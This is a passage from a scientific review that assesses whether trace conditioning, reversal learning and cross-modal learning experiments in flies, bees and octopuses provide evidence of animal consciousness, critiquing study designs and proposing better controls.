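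Some evidence supports the comparison. Distraction during training also impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning in people, and Grover and colleagues cite a similar result in mammals that connects trace conditioning with the anterior cingulate cortex. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* notes that workspace theorists give this region a key role in consciousness. In flies, a touch and a simulated sound both disturbed the memory of something seen, so information from different senses seems to compete for something they share, as the workspace theory would predict. A local explanation would be easier if the disturbance had stayed within one sense.

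*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* argues more generally that an animal can't have a ready-made circuit for every possible pair of events and every interval between them. To learn that one event predicts another after a gap, the animal must pick out the first event from everything else that happened and keep it in memory. On this view, trace conditioning is a small example of the flexible use of information that consciousness makes possible.

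This argument relies on the unproven assumption that a brain must pick out the right event in advance to bridge a gap. Instead, an event might leave a temporary chemical mark on the connections it activated, and a later burst of dopamine might strengthen only the connections that still carry the mark. Galili considers this a possible explanation for trace conditioning with odours. It fits less well with Grover and colleagues' findings, because a puff of air should not so easily disturb a passive mark. Their results suggest that flies retain the shape through ongoing neural activity, which other signals can disrupt.

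Holding information in continuing activity is not enough for consciousness. A pocket calculator holds a number on its display and loses it if someone types in another, but nobody thinks the calculator is aware of the number. In flies, according to *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*, ring neurons keep track of where an object was for tens of seconds after it disappears, which lets a fly keep heading towards a landmark it can no longer see. Flies may use this same steering memory to bridge the gap in trace conditioning.

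A supporter of Barron and Klein would not see this as an objection, because a memory used for steering fits their account of what the central complex does. But then the case for consciousness rests mostly on their theory. The press release compares the ellipsoid body with the human cerebral cortex, whereas Barron and Klein compare the central complex with the midbrain. Such loose comparisons can make the same result seem to support rival theories.

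To support the workspace theory specifically, researchers would need to show that information about the shape reaches many systems in the fly's brain and that the fly can use it in different ways. Grover and colleagues recorded from ring neurons and the dopamine neurons that supply them, so they may have found only a local loop. Flies could learn without other regions, but that doesn't rule out a broadcast, which can reach systems that a particular task doesn't need. Even a brain-wide broadcast would raise again the question of how much of the human network an animal must have.

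Most of the disagreement is about attention. The fly experiment only partly fits Droege and colleagues' proposal that failure under distraction is a better sign of consciousness than learning across a gap. The people in the human experiment had a demanding second task throughout training, while the flies received brief puffs of air that they could have ignored. A puff might interrupt activity in the ring neurons, or make the fly more alert for a moment, without drawing its attention to anything. Grover and colleagues showed that the puffs didn't change the fly's course, but this doesn't rule out either effect.

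Extra stimuli don't always impair learning, either. A second odour during the gap helped bees to learn, and *Potentiation rather than distraction in a trace fear conditioning procedure* reports a similarly surprising result in another trace conditioning experiment. A theory based on attention would have to predict which stimuli will distract an animal and which will help it.

Flies probably have some form of attention. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* describes brain activity that grows stronger when a fly looks at an object associated with the smell of banana, but adds that this could reflect automatic sorting of useful stimuli. In people, arrows shown too briefly to see can attract attention, so attending to a signal does not guarantee being conscious of it. If that is also true of flies, even proof that they attend to the shape would not settle whether they are conscious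 of it.

To test whether the puff impairs trace conditioning by diverting attention, researchers could give flies many harmless puffs before training, until the flies stopped responding, and then use the puffs as distractors. If new puffs impair trace conditioning and familiar ones don't, attention is a good explanation. If both impair it equally, the puff is probably disturbing the memory more directly. The flies might have stopped sensing the familiar puffs, so researchers would need to check that the puffs still activated the neurons that detect them.

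## Testing reversal learning in bees and flies

Bees can learn within a few dozen trials that a rewarded and an unrewarded signal have swapped roles. Much of the research is about whether they get better at this when the signals keep swapping, and honeybees and bumblebees seem to differ. But the human evidence about consciousness concerns quick adjustment to a swap rather than improvement over a series of swaps.

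### Three kinds of result

The tester starts with two signals, say a blue flower with sugar and a yellow one without. Once the bee reliably chooses blue, the tester moves the sugar to yellow and counts how many trials the bee takes to choose yellow just as reliably. In serial reversal, the tester keeps switching the sugar between the two colors.

The tester needs a criterion for "reliably". Strang (2011), in *Brain and Behaviour in Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)*, required at least eight correct choices in a run of ten before a bee went on to the reversals. A bee that guesses has about a 5% chance of meeting this criterion in any particular ten trials, but about a 40% chance of meeting it at some point in a 40-trial session. Scoring a fixed set of trials at the end of each phase is safer.

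Researchers often use the word "flexibility" for three different results. A bee may learn a single reversal quickly. It may need fewer trials for each successive reversal, which psychologists call learning to learn. Or it may learn a rule, such as staying with a colour while it is rewarded and switching after one unrewarded choice, so that it makes only one error at each reversal.

A test based on the facilitation hypothesis requires only a single quick reversal. When Travers and colleagues masked their arrows, people no longer adjusted within 100 trials to a change in what the arrows predicted. The experiment did not test whether people improve over a series of changes or discover a rule, so it gives no reason to think consciousness helps with either. Switching after one error may be simpler than it looks, because an animal that remembered only its last trial would do the same.

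### Honeybees get worse over a series

In the best-known honeybee experiment, which used the proboscis procedure, Mota and Giurfa (2010) harnessed 111 bees and presented two odours, one of them followed by sugar. They swapped the odours' roles three times over about six and a half hours, each time after five trials with each odour. As a group, the bees reversed every time, but the difference between their responses to the two odours shrank over the experiment. Sherry and Strang (2015) review this work in *Contrasting styles in cognition and behaviour in bumblebees and honeybees*.

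The group average hid large differences between bees. The researchers counted a bee as having learned a phase if it responded correctly to both odours on the last trial. By this criterion, 35 bees failed the first discrimination, 42 learned it but failed the first reversal, and 34 learned both. Many of the 42 learned to respond to the newly rewarded odour but kept responding to the old one. So 34 of the 76 bees that learned the first discrimination reversed it within ten trials. Birch allows a hundred, so those 34 pass, whatever happened later in the series.

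Those 34 bees did much worse on later reversals. The share responding to the newly rewarded odour rose by 94 percentage points during the first reversal, 59 during the second and 21 during the third. Regression to the mean explains part of the decline, because the researchers had selected these bees for getting the first reversal right. It doesn't explain the fall from 59 to 21, and the full group of 111 bees also declined.

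The bees may also have been getting full. Twenty rewards of 2 or 3 microlitres total 40 to 60 microlitres, and a honeybee's crop, the pouch in which it carries nectar, holds about 60 microlitres. Nearly all the bees still extended the proboscis for sugar at the end, but they may have been less motivated than at the start.

Free-flying honeybees, which can empty their crops at the hive, also struggle when reversals come quickly. Couvillon and Bitterman (1986), in *Performance of honeybees in reversal and ambiguous-cue problems*, had bees choose between two scented targets, one of which contained sugar solution. According to Strang, the bees coped with four reversals of eight trials each, but their accuracy fell towards chance with eight reversals of four trials each. Menzel had found a similar decline with two colours in 1969. His bees could learn to prefer one of the colours again only after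 a day shut in the hive.

Sherry and Strang also describe an experiment by Dyer and colleagues (2014), in which 32 free-flying honeybees averaged 50% correct by their third colour reversal. Four of the bees switched colours whenever the reward did, four kept choosing their original colour, and the other 24 wavered. Some bees could therefore reverse, even though the group averaged 50%.

### Bumblebees seem to improve

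Strang tested 14 free-flying bumblebees in two side-by-side boxes, one with a blue floor and one with a yellow floor. Sugar solution flowed into the artificial flower only after a bee entered the correct box, so the bee couldn't smell it beforehand. Each bee had two 40-trial sessions a day for five days, and the rewarded colour changed at every session. Seven bees completed all nine reversals. Strang and Sherry published an experiment of the same design in 2014.

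The bees made fewer errors as the reversals went on, mostly because they went back to the old colour less often just after a swap. They never got down to a single error. They improved most clearly between the first and second reversals, then levelled off and got slightly worse near the end. Strang concludes that bumblebees can learn to learn.

The bees' first choices suggest a simpler explanation. At the first reversal, all 14 bees went first to the colour that had been rewarded in the previous session. At later reversals their first choices did not differ reliably from chance, although with so few bees only a strong preference would have been detectable. By then each colour had been both rewarded and unrewarded, so the bees may have started with no strong preference. A bee that starts with no preference makes fewer errors than one that strongly prefers the wrong colour, even if it has learned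 nothing about reversing. Sherry and Strang accept part of this explanation. If an animal improves but still needs more than one error to switch, they take this as a sign that older memories still interfere and that the animal has not learned a rule.

The best evidence for a rule comes from one bee. Chittka (1998), in *Sensorimotor Learning in Bumblebees*, trained bumblebees to turn right or left in small T-shaped mazes to reach sugar. One bee had a single version of the task, which reversed repeatedly. It performed poorly for a while, but after more than seven reversals it needed only three trials to detect a new one. This shows that a bumblebee can learn to detect reversals quickly, but one animal is too few to show whether bumblebees usually do.

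Another group of bumblebees in the same study was less flexible. They learned to turn right at a blue entrance and left at a yellow one. When Chittka reversed the rule, they learned the new version as fast as the first, but when he restored the original rule, they chose at random for several hundred trials. He infers that the bees had suppressed the original memory without losing it, and that the two memories then competed.

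The largest of these bumblebee experiments on a single quick reversal is Raine and Chittka (2012), *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*. Raine and Chittka trained 15 bees from each of six colonies to take sugar from yellow artificial flowers while blue ones were empty. After at least 100 choices, the researchers moved the sugar to the blue flowers and recorded at least 100 more. Eighty of the 90 bees finished. Of the other ten, six never tried a blue flower after the swap and four stopped foraging.

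The researchers fitted each bee's errors with the curve *y = y₀ + Ae^(−x/t)*, where *y* is the number of errors in ten choices, *x* is the number of choices made, *y₀* is the level at which errors settle and *A* is how far above that level the bee starts. A larger *t* means the bee learns more slowly. If a bee starts at nine errors in ten and settles at one, a *t* of 20 means that after 20 choices it makes about four errors in ten. Bees and colonies that learned the first colour quickly also reversed quickly.

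This measure makes some bees look faster than they were. The curve begins when the bee first probes a newly rewarded flower, so a bee that visited 40 empty yellow flowers, tried a blue one and switched at once would count as very fast. All the bees also had to switch from yellow to blue, which bumblebees prefer from birth. Raine and Chittka think this preference may be why every colony learned the reversal faster than the original task. Training half the bees in the opposite direction would have shown how much the preference helped.

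Even so, bumblebees can almost certainly reverse a colour preference. In *Nicotine in floral nectar pharmacologically influences bumblebee learning of floral features*, bees that had never had nicotine chose correctly only 9% of the time in their first ten choices after the rewarded colour changed, then improved steadily. A score that far below 50% shows that they had learned the first colour well and so had a preference to reverse.

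The link between fast learning and fast reversal is weak evidence for Birch's cluster, because bees that are hungrier or have sharper senses would do better at both anyway. *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* reports a similar link in free-flying honeybees (a correlation of 0.6 in 20 bees). A better test would check whether bees that reverse quickly are also good at trace conditioning, after allowing for how fast they learn simple associations.

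### Why the two kinds of bee differ

Harnessing can't fully explain the honeybees' decline, because free-flying honeybees declined too. Harnessing matters mainly because a harnessed bee fills up and can have only a few trials. Couvillon and Bitterman's comparison suggests more directly that the number of trials in each phase matters, since honeybees coped better with eight trials than with four when the species and type of task stayed the same. Strang, whose bumblebees had 40 trials per phase, also emphasises in *Bumblebees Are More Flexible Than We Knew* that bees need enough time with each change.

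The two sets of results may have a common cause. If a bee averages its experience with each signal, repeated swaps will make it value the two more equally. With five trials in each phase, it has too little time to form a new preference, so it discriminates poorly at the end and seems to get worse. With 40 trials, it has time to relearn, and it starts each phase with a weaker preference for the wrong colour, so it makes fewer errors and seems to get better.

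Sherry and Strang suggest that foraging habits also matter. Honeybees follow their nestmates' dances to good flowers, while bumblebees have to sample flowers for themselves. Bumblebees are also quicker than honeybees to leave a food source when its nectar gets weaker and to return to it later. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in whether the bees used smell, colour or direction. Strang acknowledges that only a direct comparison could establish a difference between the species. Such a comparison would need to give both kinds of bee the same colours and the same number of trials in free flight.

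### The circuits behind reversal

Experiments with drugs suggest that honeybees need their mushroom bodies to reverse an odour discrimination, but not to learn a first one. In work from 2007, Devaud and colleagues blocked the mushroom bodies with the anaesthetic procaine. The bees could still learn two odour discriminations in a row, but could not reverse one. *GABAergic feedback signaling into the calyces of the mushroom bodies* (Boitard, Devaud and colleagues, 2015) builds on this work.

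Boitard and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible for reversal learning. Certain neurons run from the mushroom bodies' output region, the lobes, back to their input region, the calyces, where they release the inhibitory chemical GABA. The researchers trained bees to tell two odours apart, injected a drug that blocks one type of GABA receptor into the calyces, and then swapped the odours' roles. The 40 control bees learned the reversal, but the 40 drugged bees ended up responding about equally to both odours, largely because they kept responding to the one they had first learned to respond to. Drugged bees could still learn to tell two new odours apart, and injecting the drug into the lobes did not affect reversal.

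The new odours are a good control because they show that drugged bees could still smell and learn. But reversal is harder than learning to tell new odours apart. At 20 times the dose used in the main experiment, the drug prevented even simple discrimination, so the lower dose may have weakened learning in general, but only enough to affect the harder task. A tester could make the new odours more alike until undrugged bees find both tasks equally difficult.

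*Neural Organization of A3 Mushroom Body Extrinsic Neurons in the Honeybee Brain* calls the evidence for the feedback neurons' role indirect, because the researchers applied drugs to a region rather than switching off the neurons themselves. It also notes that a comparable inhibitory neuron in fruit flies, APL, makes reversal learning easier.

The evidence that first learning does not need the mushroom bodies is also mixed. Strang (2018), in *Behavioural Flexibility in Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)*, cites an experiment in which honeybees that had lost the mushroom bodies on one side as larvae could not learn an odour discrimination on that side, though losing a structure early in life may do more damage than numbing it for an hour. Strang found no correlation between bumblebees' performance on a reversal task and the volume of their mushroom bodies, so the size of the structure may matter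 little.

McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021), in *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*, studied flies that had learned to expect a shock after an odour. They identified a circuit through which omitting the shock activates dopamine neurons that normally signal reward. The omission thus acts as a reward, which can help the flies stop avoiding the odour.

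A later experiment is a reason to be cautious about calling this relief. In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons in regulating innate and learned behaviors*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) activated all the reward-signalling dopamine neurons at once. The flies immediately tried to avoid the activation, but were later attracted to the signals that had accompanied it. These neurons can therefore teach a fly to approach something without making the fly act as if it were enjoying itself at the time.

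The brain circuits involved also bear on whether reversal learning and trace conditioning belong to one cluster. Honeybees seem to need their mushroom bodies to learn odour reversals, whereas Grover and colleagues' flies needed the central complex, and apparently not the mushroom bodies, to link a shape with heat across a gap in time. The comparison is loose because the species and senses differ. But if the two abilities rely on different circuits in one animal, a mask that abolished both would be stronger evidence for a cluster than one that disrupted a single shared circuit.

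### Mistaking something else for reversal

When there are only two flowers, a bee may switch from blue to yellow just because it has stopped responding to blue, which no longer brings a reward. This is called extinction, and it can be mistaken for learning that yellow now brings a reward. The proboscis procedure avoids this problem by measuring the response to each odour separately. In free flight, a tester could add a third colour that has never brought a reward. A bee that had only stopped responding to blue would have no learned reason to prefer yellow to the new colour.

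Travers and colleagues' volunteers did not clearly show both halves of a reversal, which are losing the old response (extinction) and learning the new one. Requiring both from bees is therefore a stricter standard, but it is still sensible because extinction alone is common in very simple kinds of learning.

Habits and preferences can also distort the score. If the tester places the colours at random, a bee that always enters the left-hand box will be right half the time and will look like a bee that has no preference between the colours. Scoring left and right choices separately reveals the habit. Bees also learn blue more easily than yellow, so half should start with blue as the rewarded colour and half with yellow. When swaps follow a timetable, as in Strang's morning and afternoon sessions, bees might learn which colour is rewarded at which time of day. Strang checked for this by looking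 at the first choice of each session. A bee using the time of day should have got that choice right.

A short experiment can miss an ability that appears late. Chittka's single bee would have seemed inflexible if he had stopped after three reversals, as Mota and Giurfa did. The number of reversals therefore matters for claims about learning to learn or learning a rule. But one reversal is enough to test whether a bee can reverse quickly, provided that the bee has clearly learned the first discrimination and has enough trials to learn the second.

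## Testing cross-modal learning in bees and flies

Bumblebees that have only seen a shape can later pick it out by touch. Fruit flies that have learned about a colour and an odour together remember the odour better, even when tested on it alone. Researchers call both abilities cross-modal, but neither is quite the ability that Birch's argument requires. An older, less well-known experiment on flies comes closest.

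### Four abilities with one name

An animal may associate a signal in one sense with a signal in another, such as a sound with a smell. It may learn better from two senses at once. It may use one sense as context for another, as when a swimmer leaves the water at a whistle only if a red flag is flying. Or it may recognise by one sense an object it knows only by another, as when someone who has only seen a corkscrew finds one by touch in a dark drawer.

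Birch's claim about people concerns association, such as linking an odour with a sound or a sight. Scott and colleagues tested association by pairing hidden names with hidden professions. The McGurk illusion involves none of the four abilities. The experiments Birch cites don't show whether people need consciousness to use one sense as context for another, or to recognise by touch something they have only seen.

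Association also needs a narrower definition here than a link between any two senses. A bee that learns that an odour predicts sugar has linked smell with taste, and the volunteers in the eyeblink experiments linked a sound with a puff of air. If these counted, much ordinary conditioning would be cross-modal learning, and the list of markers would include the same ability twice. A useful test needs two signals that initially mean nothing to the animal, such as an odour and a colour.

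### Cubes and spheres in the dark

In 1688 the philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew shapes by touch, would recognise them by sight if they gained vision. Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020) tested a version of this question on bumblebees in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*.

The bees had to tell cubes from spheres. One shape offered sugar solution and the other bitter quinine. Some bees trained in the light, where a transparent cover let them see the shapes but not touch them. Others trained in darkness, where they could only feel the shapes. The researchers then tested each group in the other condition. Bees that had trained by sight spent more time than expected by chance on the sugar shape when they could only feel it, and bees that had trained by touch did the same when they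 could only see it.

Solvi and colleagues also tested bees in the same sense they had trained in. These bees recognised the shape too, so either sense alone is enough to tell a cube from a sphere. If the bees had failed to transfer what they learned to the other sense, this control would have ruled out poor eyesight or touch as the reason.

The researchers conclude that bees store shapes in a form that more than one sense can use. ABC News' *Bumblebees can create mental imagery, a 'building block of consciousness', study suggests* presents this as evidence of mental imagery. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees Solve a 17th-Century Psychological Puzzle*, Chittka explains why the result is exciting. Bees can recognise flowers and even human faces, but they could do most of this without a picture of the object, using simple detectors for features such as the angle of an edge. A detector that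 works only on light can't explain the bees' success by touch.

Ludwig Huber, a zoologist who studies the same ability in mammals and birds, offers a simpler explanation in the article. The bees may have transferred a single feature, such as sharp edges or a rounded surface, without representing the whole object. One feature is enough to tell a cube from a sphere. A better test would use two objects with the same features in different arrangements, such as an S and a T each made of four small cubes. These have the same number of edges and corners, so a bee would have to know how the parts fit together to pass.

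In the published data, the bees also spent a smaller share of their time on the sugar shape when they had to change senses than when they didn't. This is some evidence against a single memory that serves sight and touch equally well. But changing senses also meant going from light to dark or from dark to light, and animals may perform worse in changed surroundings even if they remember a shape well.

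Birch raises a different worry in the article, that the bees may already have learned in the nest how edges and curves look and feel. Human evidence suggests that such experience matters. In 2011 Held and colleagues tested five people within 48 hours of treatment that gave them sight. The patients could match objects by touch alone and by sight alone, but could not recognise by sight what they had just felt. About a week later, three of them could, without having practised the task.

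Earlier experience makes the experiment unsuitable for answering Molyneux's question. It would suit Birch's purposes, though, because a bee that had learned how edges look and feel would have associated signals from two senses. If bees can match sight and touch from birth, the experiment shows no cross-modal learning, only an inborn ability that the bees applied to a newly rewarded shape. Solvi and colleagues' result doesn't distinguish these cases.

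The experiment is good evidence that bumblebees can recognise something about an object across senses, but weak evidence that they are conscious. To strengthen the evidence for consciousness, someone would have to show that people who are shown an object but don't consciously see it are then worse at picking it out by touch than people who consciously saw it. Chittka doesn't describe any single task as a formal indicator of consciousness, but thinks his bees' many abilities together "nudge the probabilities in the right direction". Solvi warns in Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense* that the result doesn't mean bees experience the world as people do.

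### From scent and heat to sight

If bees have a general memory for shape, it should work for other senses as well. Lawson, Chittka and colleagues (2018), in *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, tested transfer from smell to sight. They drilled 24 small wells in white plastic discs and put diluted peppermint oil in eight of them, arranged in a cross or a ring. Plain oil filled the other wells, so the bees could not see the pattern. One pattern marked sugar and the other quinine. Of 67 bees that began training, 41 learned the difference, on average within about 24 landings if crosses had the sugar and 31 if rings did.

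The researchers then gave 30 of these bees unscented paper discs with red spots in the same two patterns and recorded each bee's first ten landings. Bees that had found sugar on scented crosses landed on visual crosses more often than untrained bees or bees trained on scented rings did. Bees trained on rings behaved no differently from untrained ones. A second experiment, which used water instead of quinine, had the same result.

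A memory for shape should work as well for rings as for crosses. The difference may arise because the spots of a ring all lie at the same distance from the sugar cup in the middle of the disc, while some spots of a cross lie close to it. Bees trained on crosses might have learned only to look for marks near the cup. Bees trained on rings might have learned to look for marks further out, which a cross also has. Lawson and colleagues also watched how the bees explored the discs and saw no sign that they traced the pattern of scented wells. They think a simple explanation is likely.

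The bees' first landings would be the purest measure of transfer, because the bees had not yet tried either visual pattern. First landings did not differ reliably between the groups in either experiment, though one landing per bee would reveal only a large effect.

Lawson and colleagues also trained 35 bees on discs with both scent and visual marks. The bees learned in fewer landings when the scent and marks formed the same pattern than when they formed different ones. Here the bees were learning from two senses at once, and the difference may be due as much to conflicting patterns confusing them as to matching patterns helping them.

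Harrap, Lawson and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, found no transfer between sight and temperature. They heated a ring or a bar on each artificial flower to about 33 °C and left the rest at about 25 °C. Parts of a real flower can differ by this much, and the dark parts are often the warm ones, so bees have some use for linking darkness with warmth. Twelve bees learned that warm rings marked sugar, twelve learned that warm bars did, and twelve trained on flowers without a pattern. Each bee then made 20 landings on unheated flowers with black rings or bars. All three groups responded about equally to both patterns. In the reverse experiment, 24 other bees trained on black patterns and 12 on plain flowers. Their training made no detectable difference to how they responded to warm patterns.

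The bees could learn each kind of pattern within one sense, so an inability to detect the patterns doesn't explain their failure. But the experiment was so small that it would often have missed a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between the two trained groups, even if individual bees had differed only by chance.

Harrap and colleagues suggest that scent and sight are a special case, because the nerve pathways for both meet at the input region of the mushroom bodies. A scent pattern and a matching visual pattern might cause similar activity there, so a bee trained on one would respond to the other. If so, transfer reflects how these two senses are wired together, not a memory for shape that any sense can use. Harrap and colleagues also consider that the bees may have learned only where the warm edge was, not the whole pattern.

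Transfer of a rule is harder to explain in this way. Lawson and colleagues cite work from 2001 in which honeybees learned to choose whichever odour matched one they had just smelled, then applied the same rule to things they saw. The two tasks have no particular pattern in common. However, the bees were transferring something they had already learned, while the human evidence concerns learning to link two signals.

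### Colour as context for an odour

Honeybees can use a colour to tell whether sugar will follow an odour. In *Color modulates olfactory learning in honeybees by an occasion-setting mechanism*, Mota, Giurfa and Sandoz (2011) harnessed bees and gave them the same odour 20 times, followed by sugar on ten of the trials. A coloured light came on three seconds before the odour and stayed on until after it ended, with one colour on the sugar trials and another on the rest. During the first five trials of each type, the bees extended the proboscis equally often under both colours. Over the last five, they did so more often under the colour paired with sugar.

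The researchers ran two controls. Without the lights, bees could not tell the two types of trial apart, so they were not relying on the order of trials or an accidental clue. With the lights but no odour, bees almost never responded to the colour that came with sugar. For reasons nobody understands, harnessed bees seem unable to link a colour directly with sugar unless experimenters have cut off their antennae. Yet intact bees used the same colours to tell when to respond to the odour. Psychologists call this kind of signal an occasion setter.

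Occasion setting is more complex than linking an odour with sugar, but it should add little to the case for consciousness, because none of the human experiments behind Birch's claim tested it. Mota and colleagues also cite reports of occasion setting in nematode worms, so very small nervous systems may be capable of it too.

### Flies that learn a colour and an odour together

Guo and Guo (2005), in *Crossmodal interactions between olfactory and visual learning in Drosophila*, tested tethered flies in a flight simulator. In one experiment, described in the 2022 review *Multimodal Information Processing and Associative Learning in the Insect Brain*, flies barely learned to associate a faint odour or a visual pattern with heat when they met either signal alone. When both signals accompanied the heat, the flies learned well and remembered each one even when tested on it separately.

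The other experiment, which used a procedure called sensory preconditioning, comes much closer to what Birch needs. Flies first met an odour and a pattern together, without heat. The researchers then paired only one of the two with heat. When they tested the flies with the other signal, the flies responded as though it too had been paired with heat. To pass, a fly must link two neutral signals from different senses when neither has any consequences, and use the link later. This resembles the way Scott and colleagues' volunteers met a name together with a profession.

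The flies have therefore shown roughly the right ability, but of the three abilities Birch proposes, this one still has the weakest connection with consciousness in people.

Okray, Jacob and colleagues reported both behaviour and recordings of nerve cells in a more detailed study, *Multisensory learning binds neurons into a cross-modal memory engram* (2023), but withdrew it in March 2026. According to their *Retraction Note* (2026), they could not reproduce the recordings but did replicate the behaviour. The Transmitter's *Researchers retract multisensory learning paper after failed replications* reports that another laboratory had asked to see the data and found an error in the processing. Two outside scientists told the magazine that the behavioural results were robust. The researchers have since released a version without the recordings, *Multisensory learning recruits visual neurons into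 an olfactory memory engram* (2026).

Researchers trained groups of 80 to 100 hungry flies in a T-shaped maze. Sugar came with one odour and one colour, blue or green, but not with a second odour and the other colour. Flies trained on colours alone showed no significant memory. Flies trained on both signals could choose the right colour when the test used only colours. They also did better than flies trained on odours alone, even when the test used only odours, in darkness.

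To test whether light simply made the flies more alert, the researchers showed the same colour with both odours, and the benefit disappeared. It also disappeared when they swapped the pairings at the test, so that the colour previously paired with sugar came with the wrong odour. Six hours after training, these flies did worse than flies trained on odours alone. This does not prove that the flies had linked colour with odour, because a fly with a separate memory for each signal would also be drawn to one arm of the maze by the colour and to the other by the odour.

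The best evidence for a link comes from switching neurons off. The researchers blocked a group of mushroom body neurons that mainly receive visual signals, but only during the odour test. This impaired memory in flies trained on both visual signals and odours, but not in flies trained on odours alone. After combined training, flies therefore needed part of their visual system to remember a smell in the dark. They also needed a neuron called DPM, which releases serotonin and connects the visual and odour-sensitive cells.

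Okray and colleagues infer that the odour brings back the memory of the colour. A reviewer of *Multisensory learning recruits visual neurons into an olfactory memory engram* points out that the visual neurons might instead give a general boost to the cells that identify the odour. The lost recordings might have settled this. Researchers could also test this behaviourally by pairing the colour alone with shocks after the combined training, then testing the odour. If the odour brings back the memory of the colour, the flies should now be less attracted to the odour.

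Learning from two senses isn't always an advantage. Okray and colleagues found that it helped when they used shocks instead of sugar, but *Aversive Bimodal Associations Differently Impact Visual and Olfactory Memory Performance in Drosophila* reports that combined training improved flies' weak memory for visual signals and worsened their strong memory for odours in the short term. One signal may weaken memory for the other as well as strengthen it, and the weaker memory seems to benefit more. However, stronger memory is not the ability that Birch's claim concerns.

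### Ruling out innate matching

A test of cross-modal learning should pair signals that have no natural connection, and reverse the pairing for half the animals. Suppose bumblebees walk to their feeding area through a corridor that contains no sugar. For half of them, the air smells of lemon whenever the light is blue and of lavender whenever it is green. The other half get lemon with green and lavender with blue. The tester then trains all the bees under white light to expect sugar with lemon and quinine with lavender. Finally, the bees choose between blue and green flowers that have no scent and contain only water.

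If bees match lemon with blue from birth, or just like blue, both halves will prefer blue. If they have learned the link, the first half will prefer blue and the second green. The tester can also separate the effects of bias and learning when both are present. If the first half choose blue 75% of the time and the second half 55%, the average of 65% reflects a shared bias towards blue, and each half's 10-point difference from that average reflects learning.

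Another group should meet the same odours and colours at separate times, to check for existing preferences. Harrap and colleagues found that bees with no training on visual patterns still favoured the warm rings, scoring 61% where indifference would give 50%. If the researchers had trained bees only on black rings and left out the untrained group, they might have mistaken this preference for transfer. The tester should also record first choices separately and clean the flowers between visits, because bees leave scent marks.

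A tester can't reverse the pairing of look and feel with the shapes Solvi and colleagues used, because a cube always looks and feels like a cube. The tester could instead vary the blocks' surfaces, so that half the bees get rough striped blocks and smooth plain ones, and the rest get the reverse. After handling both kinds in the light, the bees would learn in darkness that rough blocks have sugar, and would then choose between striped and plain blocks behind a transparent cover. Raising bees in the dark would help to answer Molyneux's question, but it would not show whether they can learn a new link between look and feel.

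Birch also predicts that masking will abolish links between senses but not links within one sense. The test therefore needs a version with two visual signals, such as a colour and a pattern, adjusted until unmasked bees find it about as hard as the cross-modal version.

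## Testing octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of molluscs with large brains. Many researchers are more confident that cephalopods are conscious than that bees are, but there is less evidence from cephalopods on the three kinds of learning that Birch chose. Experimenters have tested reversal learning in dozens of octopuses and a few cuttlefish. There is one good demonstration of transfer between senses, and there seems to be no controlled test of trace conditioning.

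### Octopuses and reversal

In the late 1950s and 1960s, several researchers taught octopuses to attack one plastic shape and leave another alone, then swapped the shapes' roles. The results conflict, as Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*. J. Z. Young swapped the roles every day, whether or not the octopuses had learned the current rule. His 26 animals did worse as the reversals went on, but they also attacked less. They got an electric shock for attacking the wrong shape, so they may have become wary rather than confused.

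In 1964, Mackintosh and Mackintosh let ten octopuses choose between two rectangles, without shocks. Each animal completed 7 to 14 reversals, and they made fewer errors as they went on. One octopus completed a reversal with a single error, which is the best possible score, but this could have been luck. The octopuses needed eight correct choices in ten to pass, and an animal choosing at random would make at most one error in its first ten choices about 1% of the time. Together the octopuses completed at least 70 reversals, so one such score is weak evidence that an octopus had learned a rule.

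In these early experiments, the researchers probably lowered the shapes into the tank by hand in full view of the octopus, so they could have given it accidental clues. In some experiments, they also showed the newly rewarded shape alone after each swap, because octopuses that got a shock for choosing the previously rewarded shape often stopped attacking. Showing the new shape alone taught the animals part of the reversal before the researchers began counting errors.

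Bublitz and colleagues avoided both problems by showing the shapes on a monitor, hiding behind curtains and using only food as a reward. They swapped the shapes once an octopus had chosen correctly at least 80% of the time in two sessions of 16 to 20 trials. One of the four octopuses completed four reversals, making 305 errors on the first, then 93, 90 and 28. It stopped cooperating during the fifth, probably because of old age. Another completed one reversal, and the other two completed none, although one of them had 1,463 trials.

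Two of the octopuses that failed did worse than they would have by guessing. The one with 1,463 trials chose the newly rewarded shape 42% of the time. The one that completed a single reversal chose correctly in 29% of 544 trials on its second. Before training, this octopus had chosen the vertical rectangle ten times out of ten. The first reversal rewarded it for returning to that shape, and the second required it to stop choosing it again. A strong preference can therefore make an octopus look flexible on one reversal and inflexible on the next.

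A choice between left and right should reduce this problem, so Bublitz, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2021), in *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, rewarded octopuses for touching a tube on one side of the tank. At first this task was harder than the one with shapes. Two octopuses failed to learn even the original side in 40 sessions. The researchers then started lowering a black rod into the water after each wrong choice, and both octopuses learned within seven sessions. Four others were trained with the rod from the start. The table leaves out a seventh octopus, whose training had been different.

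| Octopus | Reversals completed | Sessions on first reversal | Errors on first reversal | Errors on last reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 113 | 35 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 47 | 62 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 94 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 60 | 33 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 122 | 42 |
| 7 | 2 | 10 | 91 | 46 |

Five of the six octopuses made fewer errors on their last reversal than on their first. The exception, octopus 2, stopped cooperating soon afterwards. Octopus 4 had the best score, with seven errors on its seventh reversal. But all the results after the fifth reversal come from octopuses 1 and 4, so it is unclear how much a typical octopus would improve.

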